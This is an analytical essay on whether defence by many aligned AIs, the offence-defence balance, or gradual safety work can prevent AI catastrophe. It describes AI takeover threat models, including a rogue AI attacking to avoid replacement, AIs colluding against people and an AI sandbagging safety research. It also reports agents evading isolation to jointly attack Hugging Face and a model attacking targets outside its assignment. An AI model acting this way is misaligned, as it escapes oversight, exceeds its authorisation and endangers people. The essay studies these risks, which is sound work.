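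Item 6 therefore contains two requirements. The first, that somebody prevent the fatal AGI before anyone can build it, holds whether one actor does this or twenty do. The second, that those who do it must run an AI capable of killing everyone, holds for a laboratory or a small group of laboratories acting against the wishes of states. For a large enough group of states, it holds only if the holdouts are too strong to be stopped by ordinary means.

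## Whether many aligned AIs could contain a rogue one

A group of states that wants to stop every dangerous project has to find the projects and overrule the people who run them. Defence by many actors would avoid both tasks. Builders could carry on, and when some of them made bad mistakes, the aligned AIs in everyone else's hands would keep a rogue AI from doing much harm. This plan accepts that the ability to build a fatal AI will spread and that somebody will build an unaligned one. It rejects the no-containment premise, so it depends on a high value of d, the chance that other actors contain a failure, in the formula for accumulated risk.

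### Free energy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano uses "free energy" to mean easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as a flaw in a bank's software, idle chips in a data centre, a well-paid job that no AI does yet or an invention within easy reach. An AI that escaped into a world full of these could quickly become rich and powerful. If thousands of aligned AIs had already repaired the software, rented the chips, taken the jobs and made the inventions, the escaped AI would have to compete for every gain with rivals that were about as capable and had far more resources.

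Christiano expects much of this to happen by default. Developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, so an AI that hid its abilities would be replaced by one that showed them. Before any AI can design molecular machinery, people will therefore have had AIs that could do something slightly less impressive. Those earlier AIs will either have advanced human research enormously or have killed people "in more boring ways". The second possibility is a large exception, and Christiano himself sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. The plan works only if most of the AIs already in place are aligned, because unaligned AIs that took the jobs and the chips would control the world once they had used up the free energy.

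Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, doubt containment for a different reason. Law-abiding AIs can take only lawful opportunities, so theft, hijacked computers and hired criminals remain available to a rogue AI. A takeover may also need only a small share of the economy. The objection is weaker for crimes that defenders can prevent without committing them. For example, a bank that repairs its software becomes harder for every thief to rob. But there is no similar fix for people's willingness to believe a persuasive stranger or take the stranger's money.

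### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano had already given a more exact version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning resources such as money, computing power and knowledge that are useful whatever their owner's final goals. If people with aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 1%, they should keep roughly 99% of the influence.

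The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a mathematician can prove that a player has a strategy at least as good as the opponent's by pointing out that the player could copy it. The player doesn't have to actually copy it for the proof to work. Even if the strategy-stealing assumption is true, the rogue AI keeps its 1%, and people can live with that only if it cannot use the 1% to kill them.

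Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption might fail. Training an AI to pursue a goal that anyone can check, such as making money, is easier than training it to help people live well. Simple goals also make it easier to design institutions and recruit allies, so a rogue AI with a simple goal would have several advantages. People also have to stay alive, and a machine in a disused mine could survive an epidemic that its human rivals could not. People have to keep reading, talking and trading while AIs try to persuade them. They also want much besides long-run influence, so they will spend resources that an unaligned AI would invest.

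The mathematical result behind the assumption applies to games in which one side gains only what the other loses. A conflict with a rogue AI is different, because both sides can lose everything. Suppose the AI demands 30% of the world's resources and threatens an attack with a 40% chance of killing everyone and destroying everything of value. People who value the future in proportion to their share of it do better to give in, since keeping 70% for certain is worth more to them than a 60% chance of keeping everything. They cannot make the same threat, because nobody would believe that they would carry it out. The side that minds extinction less also has an advantage, because it can take risks that frighten the other into giving way.

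A surprise attack is hard for defenders to copy because they would have to destroy the rogue AI before it attacks, which requires knowing that it exists and where it is running.

Wei Dai, another regular participant in these debates, thought that Christiano was proposing the goal of making strategy-stealing possible. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for another argument. Dai wrote that the goal makes sense if a fair share of influence would secure most of what people want and if the goal is not too hard to achieve. If either condition fails, it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent them together. The first option amounts to a pivotal act and the second to an international halt.

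Dai also saw a tension between obedience and success, because people make mistakes about their own interests, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than an unaligned AI with nobody to obey. People also can't adopt a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that a user's wish could be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower wishes, like arranging an appointment or fixing a bug, to explain why such an AI would be safe. Christiano thought his position was consistent, because he meant what the user would want on reflection, but other readers found it confusing.

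The dispute matters for defence because a defender's AI would have to plan on its own, with a broad mandate, against an opponent that does the same. The difficulties Yudkowsky describes in aligning powerful planners therefore apply to the defenders' AIs too. Having many defenders helps somewhat, because one can fail without everyone dying, as long as the others contain the failure.

### Why defenders might hold back

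Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios powerful good AGIs would fail to defend the world against bad ones, partly because attack is often easier than defence. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who reached a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes Byrnes as mainly concerned with early, wholly ruthless attacks, especially ones that set off a nuclear war. Defenders would gain nothing by retaliating in kind, because that would kill more people and the AI may have no cities to lose.

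Byrnes also doubts that people would trust good AGIs with the power they need. An AGI that guards a country's networks at machine speed must be able to rewrite software and shut down computers without waiting for permission. An owner who is unsure whether it is aligned will reasonably refuse to allow this, while a rogue AI has whatever access it can steal. Responsible owners will also be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively, for instance to break into a stranger's computer and delete a rogue copy, so the most careful people may mount the weakest defence.

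Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. He also considers three extreme measures, none of which he thinks people are likely to carry out: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, building friendly AGIs that defend the world and do not accept correction, or setting up a huge defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Forcible prevention is already the requirement in item 6. Friendly AGIs that do not accept correction would solve the problem of trust by removing the owner's control. Their builders would therefore have to get their aims right at the outset, which is harder than aligning an AI for one limited task. A defence system set up after a catastrophe would help only if people were still able to build it.

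Firms already let security software delete files and disconnect computers without asking, because years of use have shown them how often it errs. Owners could come to trust an AGI in the same way, extending its powers gradually, if they had the time. Byrnes's case is therefore strongest if the first dangerous AI arrives soon after the first AI that could guard against it.

### Defenders under the law

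Barten and Martin consider defensive AIs that do what their operators intend. These AIs must respect the legal duties of their operators, whether people, companies or states, while a rogue AI can break any law. They compare five bodies that might run a defensive AI. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but do little beyond them. A police force can act only on its own territory, and only after a crime. An army can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as war, and a secret service runs the same risk if anyone discovers its operations. The fifth is an AI that has taken over the functions of a state and can do whatever the constitution allows.

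An AI that gained power entirely by lawful persuasion would never give the police grounds to act. Its owner may not stop it either. Some owners may want their AI to take over the world because they believe it would run things better, and others may not believe it is dangerous.

Barten and Martin acknowledge that defenders also have advantages. Defenders can raise money and hire staff openly, and the public and the authorities are more likely to cooperate with them. Governments can also change the law, as they do in wartime, though permissive rules for defensive AIs might themselves be dangerous. The legal handicap therefore matters most in a fast attack, when governments would have no time to pass new laws. One of Barten and Martin's two scenarios is a "blitz" by an AI that attacks from inside a laboratory before it can be confident of winning. It might gamble because it expects its developer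 to replace it soon, or because it overrates its chances. Defenders would have a better chance of defeating such an attack than one the AI had prepared for years.

Barten and Martin's more general worry is the "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the defence fails. If defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each of five domains, they hold all five only 77% of the time. If they are certain to hold four but have a 50% chance in the fifth, their overall chance is 50%, and more spending on the other four will not raise it. Several layers of defence against the same attack work much better, since one layer can catch what another misses. Barten and Martin judge, in estimates they call speculative, that attackers now have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, and that the balance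 in persuasion is unclear.

The theorem is close to a definition, and the hard question is which domains are enough. A pathogen could kill most people, but it would not give an AI workers to run its power stations and chip factories. An AI that still depended on human labour would have good reason not to release one until it had robots that could do the work. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to free itself of human infrastructure quickly, and if he is right, its need for workers would not protect people for long. That need might not restrain malicious people at all, because some would accept the collapse of civilisation.

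In a comment on the post, Herd wrote that the defences in Barten and Martin's framework would work against AGI but not really against a superintelligence that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He thought they might provide months to years of improved safety, which could still be crucial.

### If the AIs obey and their owners attack

Herd's own argument assumes that alignment mostly succeeds. He expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of the people in charge of them. Nobody performs a pivotal act, because progress is too gradual to give the leader overwhelming power and because an attempt might start a nuclear war. More and more people then command AGIs that can improve themselves, until one of these people orders an AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over. The p in the earlier formula never reaches zero, because someone can always order an aligned AI to do what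 it would not have done unprompted.

Herd says better network security would not prevent this. The AGI could build self-replicating factories in remote places, underground or even off Earth, and develop weapons there until one worked. He compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. People who would rather rule the world than share it are in that position. For people who would rather live in peace, the decision depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose a peaceful player values peace at 100, ruling the world at 60 and defeat at 0, and a first strike works 80% of the time. Striking is then worth 48. If each of five rivals has a 10% chance of striking first, waiting is worth 59, so the player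 waits. With eight such rivals, waiting is worth 43, and the same player strikes. The numbers are invented, but with numbers like these the spread of AGI alone could turn a stable peace into a war. Herd thinks people could survive a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

He mentions nuclear weapons as a similar standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine participants. One commenter suggested that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. That would require the others to identify the attacker and survive its first strike, and a hidden AGI with new weapons might prevent both.

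Another commenter argued that the others would have AGIs too, so defenders' resources would grow as fast as attackers'. Herd answered that the worst people would be the first to expand without restraint, because better people would hesitate to turn the Moon into an arms factory. He added that attackers have a physical advantage, since it is easy to release a great deal of energy and very hard to build anything that withstands it. But he accepted that the real dynamics were more complicated and unknown.

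A third commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker wins, it can stop others from building AGI, so a pivotal act was feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker does not really win. One reply was that an act can be feasible but difficult and bloody, so decent people put it off until someone worse does it.

Defence by many actors and the pivotal act both depend on whether the first attacker would get a decisive advantage. If it would, many aligned AIs cannot protect anyone, and Yudkowsky has a good case that somebody must use the advantage for good before somebody else uses it for harm. If it would not, defence has a chance, and no laboratory could have carried out a pivotal act by force. In a worse case, an actor could kill everyone but could not stop others from doing so. Then neither plan works, and people can only try to prevent the attack by agreement.

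### The record of attack and defence

Most of these arguments depend on the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence spending. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues that there is little historical evidence that the balance has shifted much, even after technological revolutions. For example, attackers have not overwhelmed the defenders of computer networks, even though computing has become millions of times cheaper. In his response, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed that the balance is a crux in deciding how pessimistic to be about humanity's chances against a misaligned AGI.

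Tabarrok argued in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) that any shift towards attack partly corrects itself, because the more a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on protection. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that neutralised the drones and cost less than the carriers it would otherwise lose.

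This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that consider only the attacker's new tools, but it is less reassuring about a rogue AI. Defenders have to learn of the threat in time to spend the money, and an attack that kills everyone gives nobody a chance to adjust. A small average loss from one decade to the next also doesn't rule out a rare disaster that has not happened yet. The most dangerous case so far is nuclear weapons, and states have survived it without a good defence. They cannot reliably stop a large nuclear attack and have relied on deterrence, which works on opponents with something to lose.

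In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) conjecture that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth in many cases favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high enough. For example, suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, with the same chance of finding each one. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and the defenders miss. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, attackers have a 9% chance of finding at least one they can use. If both sides search harder and raise their chance of finding each flaw to 50%, the attackers' chance of having a usable flaw rises to 94%. If both reach 99%, it falls back to 9%.

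Cheap AI labour could make software much more dangerous for a while and then much safer, and the outcome would depend on whether people survived the dangerous period. The example's assumptions favour defenders, though. With a thousand flaws instead of ten, attackers who found 99% of them would still have about ten they could use, and finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the repair. Scale may also have a different effect in biology, where defenders have to make a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people, while an attacker needs only one pathogen that works.

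Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's conjecture, the lag between leading developers and their followers matters in a new way. If the first companies to have a strong AI use it to repair software, they have only until somebody less careful has an equally good one. For cyberattack skills, the lag was recently about four to seven months, which is perhaps enough time to repair the most important systems but not every old machine in a hospital or power station. Defence by many actors therefore has a deadline too, and it recurs with each new level of capability.

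### Whether the AIs would side with one another

Everything so far assumes that the aligned AIs will oppose the rogue one. In items 34 and 35, however, Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to side with each other against people, even if they don't like one another or share a goal. In his example, one AI pursues staples and the other paperclips. Item 35 supposes that the AIs can reason about each other's code well enough to check that a promise is binding, which he thinks nothing at a human level could do.

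The argument seems sound for the AIs he describes. Two systems that both want something people would forbid share an interest in disabling people, and they can settle their disagreement about staples afterward. Humans compete with and restrain one another, but this has done little to protect chimpanzees from us. A balance of power among twenty unaligned superintelligences would likewise protect the superintelligences rather than people.

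However, all twenty superintelligences in item 34 are unaligned. If nineteen of them instead acted for human owners, those nineteen would have reason to refuse a bargain that leaves out humanity. The remaining AI would also take a risk by proposing it, because an aligned AI would report the offer. Suppose each AI that inspects another's work has a 20% chance of being secretly unaligned. If people use three inspectors whose failures are independent, the chance that all three are unaligned and could conspire is 0.8%. If the three are copies of one model, it is 20%.

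Items 34 and 35 therefore count against defence by many actors only if alignment has already failed in most of the AIs, or in the ones people rely on. That could easily happen, since builders who share a method may all fail together. Yudkowsky expects the usual method to fail for all of them. If so, he needs no separate argument about collusion, because there would be no aligned defenders to corrupt. The two items add most to his argument in intermediate cases, where people know that some AIs are unaligned and hope to use them against each other.

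Aligned AIs might still make deals that harm people other than their owners. An AI that faithfully serves one government could accept a deal with a rogue AI if the deal harmed only a rival state, and that government might approve, as governments have often made deals with other countries' enemies. People without a powerful AI of their own would then be in much the same position as humanity in item 34, even though every AI except the rogue one was doing what its owner wanted.

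### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

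The incident makes one part of item 35 more plausible. Agents far short of superintelligence cooperated despite the barriers between them, without needing to verify one another's code. This is a concern for proposals to have many copies of a model police each other. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out were a large minority, but they did not prevent the attack.

It is weaker evidence about the rest. All the agents belonged to one developer and had the same kind of task, so their cooperation shows little about whether AIs from different developers would cooperate when they serve rival owners. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, a much more limited aim than seizing power. People also contained the attack. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*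 (August 2026), the company established on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. A week would be far too slow against an AI that could do irreparable harm in a day.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. Bonfanti (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the offense-defense balance in cyber security*, thought it difficult to tell which side would benefit more. Since then, testers have documented rapid growth in AI's attacking skill, but mostly on simulated networks without active defenders. Skill at finding flaws also helps people repair them, and how much it helps each side depends on who has access to it and how quickly they act.

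Developers are trying to influence this by limiting access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. Such a policy keeps the tools from criminals, but also from most of the organisations that criminals attack.

Byrnes's point about trust also has some support. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives results from AISI's tests of an early version of the model without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. An owner who knew this would have good reason to hesitate before giving such an AI wide powers over real networks,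 even for defence. The safeguards may make the released version behave better, but the figures suggest that a more skilled model need not be more trustworthy.

### What a stable balance could still lose

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any attack or conspiracy, even if the defenders stop every rogue AI from getting far and the owners keep the peace. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread through human minds. As AIs fill these roles, the people who run companies and governments have less reason to look after everybody else.

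Voting and consumer choice would remain for a time, but people who no longer supply much labour, money or force would have few ways to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of human influence in one part of society to cause losses in others. A company that makes profits without workers can use the money to lobby for favourable laws, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens. They think the loss of influence could become permanent.

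If aligned AIs do what their owners want, the owners could tell them to stop, but that would protect only people who own a powerful AI. Even the owners might be unable to stop, because a company that insists on human judgement may lose business to one that does not, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who delegates to AI. Each might prefer that everyone kept people in charge, yet be unwilling to accept the losses from doing so alone.

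This argument depends on incentives whose strength nobody can yet measure. Welfare states support millions of people who do no paid work, and voters could pass laws while they still have the power to enforce them. But one commenter on Herd's post thought a peaceful loss of control more likely than a war between people with AGIs. In the commenter's view, people would hand over more and more decisions as AIs became able to make them, until most of the important actors were AIs. To prevent that, competitors would have to agree to keep people in roles that machines could fill more cheaply, and much of the appeal of defence by many actors is that it seems to work without such agreements.

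## Whether safety can be built up in small steps

A pivotal act and a defence against a rogue AI both have to succeed at a moment of great danger. Some people expect the danger to shrink more gradually, as different institutions make many modest improvements over several years, none of which would save the world on its own. Christiano takes this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that no particular act needs to be pivotal. If he is right, nobody has to stop all the other builders at once, so it would not matter that a weak AI cannot do this.

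### Gradual change and decisive events

The commenter under Arnold's post who wanted to drop the phrase "pivotal act" argued that people who use it to divide actions into two kinds tend to divide other things to match. They treat strong AIs as able to perform pivotal acts and weak ones as unable to, and they treat tools for looking inside models as helpful with weak systems but not with strong ones. The commenter thought this replaced a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve.

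The commenter's example was a nuclear power station, where engineers provide most of the safety by working on a large share of the things that could cause an accident, adding several layers of protection, and keeping one failure from setting off the next. Heroes can sometimes save a plant too, and armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor. But the commenter expected most of the safety of AI to come from the kind of work that engineers do. Commercial incentives might help, if aligned AIs perform better or if alignment research helps companies design more competitive systems, though the commenter did not claim that these incentives would be enough.

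A defender of pivotal acts replied that people cannot tell from a general rule about complex systems whether a particular case is an exception, and that those who rely on the rule too heavily when it does not apply die. The commenter had also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. The defender thought this proved little, because AGI is new and its effects will depend on facts about computer science and how engineers work.

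Two differences weaken the comparison with nuclear power. A power station has one operator and a regulator can close it, whereas AI has many builders. Engineers also learned where to put many of the safety layers by studying accidents that most people survived, but if the lethality premise is true, no one would survive the worst AI accident to learn from it.

The two participants may also have disagreed less than they thought. The commenter distinguished the claim that no smooth path to safety exists from the claim that people will not follow one without deliberate effort, and found only the second plausible. The formula for accumulated risk supports the commenter's doubt about the first claim. In the earlier case, there are six capable actors, their number doubles every two years, each has a 5% yearly rate of failure, and defences contain 90% of failures. The chance of surviving ten years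 is then 7%. If better alignment methods also halve each actor's rate of failure every three years, the chance rises to 57%, but it still tends to zero in the long run. If better defences also halve the share of failures that escape containment every three years, the chance is 84% after ten years and never falls below 77%. Neither improvement would be enough alone, and together they would make the world safe gradually, not in any identifiable year.

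So partial measures can add up, contrary to what Arnold feared, but they have to reduce the risk faster than the spread of AI increases it. Arnold could fairly answer that people who propose modest measures rarely estimate how quickly the risk would fall. The defender of pivotal acts similarly complained that vague plans feel more hopeful because nobody has to work out the sequence of events.

### Two feedback loops

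Christiano expects AI to speed up safety work. He thinks AIs will be able to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He accepts that this does not solve the problem, since AIs may fail to solve what people could not.

He also separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures, because researchers already have toy models of alignment failure to study and standards for understanding models that they cannot yet meet. He thinks the difficulty is mainly institutional, because companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing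 will force them to solve it until it is too late.

This makes his hope for convincing demonstrations of the danger harder to assess. He thinks there may be no strong consensus about the risk until AIs already pose a meaningful chance of extinction every year, and that even with a consensus the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

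In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AIs help researchers build still better AIs. In the safety loop, people use AIs that they can already run safely to get better at making more capable AIs safe, measuring and forecasting the risk, and holding back when they need to. Those improvements let them safely run more capable AIs, which then help more. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AIs did most of the work on capabilities while alignment still depended on human researchers, Carlsmith would expect people to lose control quickly, unless they held capabilities back for a long time.

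He calls the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Many people and systems would contribute, and no single contribution would have to be dramatic. Besides doing alignment research, AIs could repair software, look for rogue AIs, forecast risks, and help governments negotiate agreements and check that others keep them.

The plan works best in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to limit them. He suggests that if people can hold back AI development for only a limited time, it may be best to do so there, when AIs are most able to use the delay well. But he concedes that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who promises to race to the brink and then stop. Earlier pauses might also make later ones easier by building institutions and habits.

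He lists three fundamental objections. People may be unable to judge whether an AI has done safety research well, and so may fail to get good research out of it. An AI that wants power may quietly do bad safety work while doing good capabilities work. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. His practical worries include that AIs may learn to speed up capabilities research well before they can help with safety, and that companies may spend too little on the safety loop even if it would work.

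One commenter raised a problem that matters more for the spread premise. Carlsmith's diagrams show a single developer, with one level of capability it has reached and one it can handle safely, but in reality each developer has its own levels, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had left this out for simplicity and had mentioned it in an earlier essay. That is reasonable for a diagram, but a safety loop inside one careful company doesn't protect against a careless one unless the careless one copies its methods or somebody defends the rest of the world.

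### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to build those defences. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised and democratic acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) presents it as a way to spread AI's power across society while avoiding both unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control.

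He then applied it to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI controls the world's leading AI projects and spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the few survivors with drones.

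Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

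He calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous whatever people do, and he does not expect defenders to win cleanly. He aims to make an attack likely to fail at least partly, which should deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Deterrence is plausible for an AI with much to lose, but less so for one that expects its developer to replace it next month.

### A biological attack

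Disease is a good test of Buterin's idea because the layers are concrete and their effects can be multiplied together. He combines better air, rapid detection and stronger immunity. Barten and Martin add screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would also obstruct an AI that emails sequences to a commercial lab, as in Yudkowsky's example. Neither source gives a timetable, so the speeds below are rough judgements.

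| Layer | What it stops | What could get past it | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Someone buying the parts of a known pathogen | Unfamiliar sequences; suppliers that do not screen | Months for the main suppliers, since it needs no AI |
| Sequencing viruses in the environment | A new pathogen spreading unnoticed | Spread in places without sensors; tampering with the results | A year or two for large cities, longer elsewhere |
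| Continuous testing and early isolation | Infected people passing the disease on before they feel ill | People who cannot or will not isolate | Years, because the tests are still in development |
| Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps | Most airborne spread indoors | Spread by touch, food or insects; buildings without the equipment | Years, because there are so many buildings |
| Vaccines and immune boosters | Infection or severe illness | A pathogen designed to evade them | Under a year for a first vaccine, as with COVID-19, and longer for billions of doses |

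Buterin suggests that better air might cut transmission fourfold, early isolation threefold and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it eighteenfold. Textbooks usually give measles a basic reproduction number of 12 to 18, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody has any protection. Dividing by eighteen brings that to one or less, and at that level an outbreak stops growing. Buterin concludes that layers like these could stop every existing airborne disease, and he thinks much better figures are possible.

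These are illustrative guesses, and they leave no margin against the highest estimate for measles, let alone a pathogen designed to spread better. They also assume that people install the layers nearly everywhere. Suppose filters and lamps cut transmission fourfold wherever people fit them, but half of all infections would happen in places without them. Better air would then cut transmission only 1.6-fold overall, and the three layers together would cut it about sevenfold. Each person with a measles-like disease would still infect around two others, so the epidemic would slow but not end.

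In an ordinary epidemic, the layers would fail separately. Lamps, for example, keep working when people refuse a vaccine. But an intelligent attacker would look for a way to defeat all the layers at once. If each of four layers independently lets through one attack in five, only 0.16% of attacks get past all four. If the attacker also has a 5% chance of disabling every layer together, though, about 5% of attacks succeed, and adding a fifth layer hardly helps.

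Buterin says that avoiding that kind of failure requires that local authorities outside the attacker's control run physical security, that the attacker cannot hack every country's defences at once, and that it does not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Sensors and testing networks are the most exposed to hacking, while isolation and vaccination depend most on public trust. Filters and lamps are slow to deploy, but once installed they are hard to turn off because they are little exposed to hacking and need little public trust. Buterin admits that his biological layers do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules.

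The deeper problem is who would design and build the layers. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that in this scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to develop a defensive technology that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, thought that this might expose them. Human experts could draw up their own list of the fifty most promising defences and compare it with the AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. He argued that many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules that prevent it from gaining unaccountable power, but its failure to do so does not convince everybody that the company is evil. The employees of a future laboratory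 would have similar trouble telling a hostile AI from one whose priorities merely differed from theirs. Davidson's test seems worth doing, but it would catch only omissions that the experts could recognise, and somebody would then have to act on them.

### How fast the layers have to arrive

If builders do not become more careful, the yearly risk falls only if the undefended share falls faster than the number of capable actors rises. If that number doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. Defences that miss one attack in ten today would then have to miss no more than one in 320 to keep the yearly risk from growing. A single eighteenfold reduction in the undefended share would offset only about eight years of growth, so defenders have to keep improving. Delays also matter, because a layer of defence that takes four years to install arrives when there are four times as many actors.

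Kokotajlo agrees that people could prepare against any particular attack, but he doubts that defenders would be close enough to the leader to do it in time. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too big. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

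Davidson answered that installing infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so a six-month delay seems fine. This is a good reply if the attacker needs factories and armies of robots, but a poor one for biology, where the attacker may need only a small laboratory while the defenders have to refit millions of buildings.

How much a six-month lead matters also depends on the pace of progress. Buterin told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth keeps accelerating, the leader pulls further ahead. A developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as powerful as its follower if power doubles every year, and 64 times as powerful if it doubles every month. Buterin thinks the worst case is a sudden leap that its discoverer can use at once to find all the other improvements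 before anyone else.

Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, questioned whether people would build the defences even if they had time. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that governments did not end risky laboratory work on viruses after COVID-19, let alone invest massively in fast defences. His examples do not show that a defence is impossible, but they are a good reason not to assume that people will build one as soon as they can. This matters for the formula because d depends on the defences people have actually installed.

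### Against superintelligence

Seth Herd doubts that either Buterin's ideas or Barten and Martin's defences would do more than delay a superintelligence. In *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, a response to Buterin's earlier interview, he describes three lasting ways to survive, none of them easy. People could give trustworthy people control of an obedient AGI, release an AGI with good values of its own and hope they had got those values exactly right, or stop developing AGI.

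His doubt is reasonable because every layer in the table blocks a route that people have already thought of, and a superintelligence would probably find a better one. Buterin answers that the defenders would have AIs too, only slightly less capable than the attacker's. He imagines officials using a loyal AI adviser to protect themselves from a brilliant persuader. Kokotajlo replies that in the bad ending of *AI 2027* nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Sensors and filters can compensate for some alignment failures in AIs of modest ability, but at higher levels of ability the defence again depends on having aligned AIs.

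A few extra months or years could still be very valuable if people use the time to make the next AIs safer. Christiano expects AIs to contribute a great deal of alignment research during that time. If they can't, the extra time would help much less.

### What becomes of item 7

Building safety in small steps does not require a weak AI to stop every other AGI project, so item 7 does not refute that approach. Yudkowsky's point about evenly matched opponents also has little bearing on much of the work, because installing an air filter or screening DNA orders does not require outwitting a determined rival.

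But a version of the difficulty remains. Carlsmith worries that there may be no level of capability at which AIs are useful enough to help and still safe to use. The problem is most serious for alignment research, which Yudkowsky thought more dangerous to hand to an AI than molecular engineering. If he is right, people could safely use AIs for many useful jobs but not for alignment research, on which the other jobs eventually depend.

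The boundary between safe and dangerous AIs can move, though, as the world's defences improve. Stronger countermeasures, which AIs can help build, widen what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. He doubts that countermeasures alone could ever contain a superintelligence. If he is right, people who build one will eventually rely on AIs that could disempower humanity but choose not to. The first critical try would still come, but after more research, and perhaps in a world where a hostile AI had fewer routes to power and needed more accomplices.

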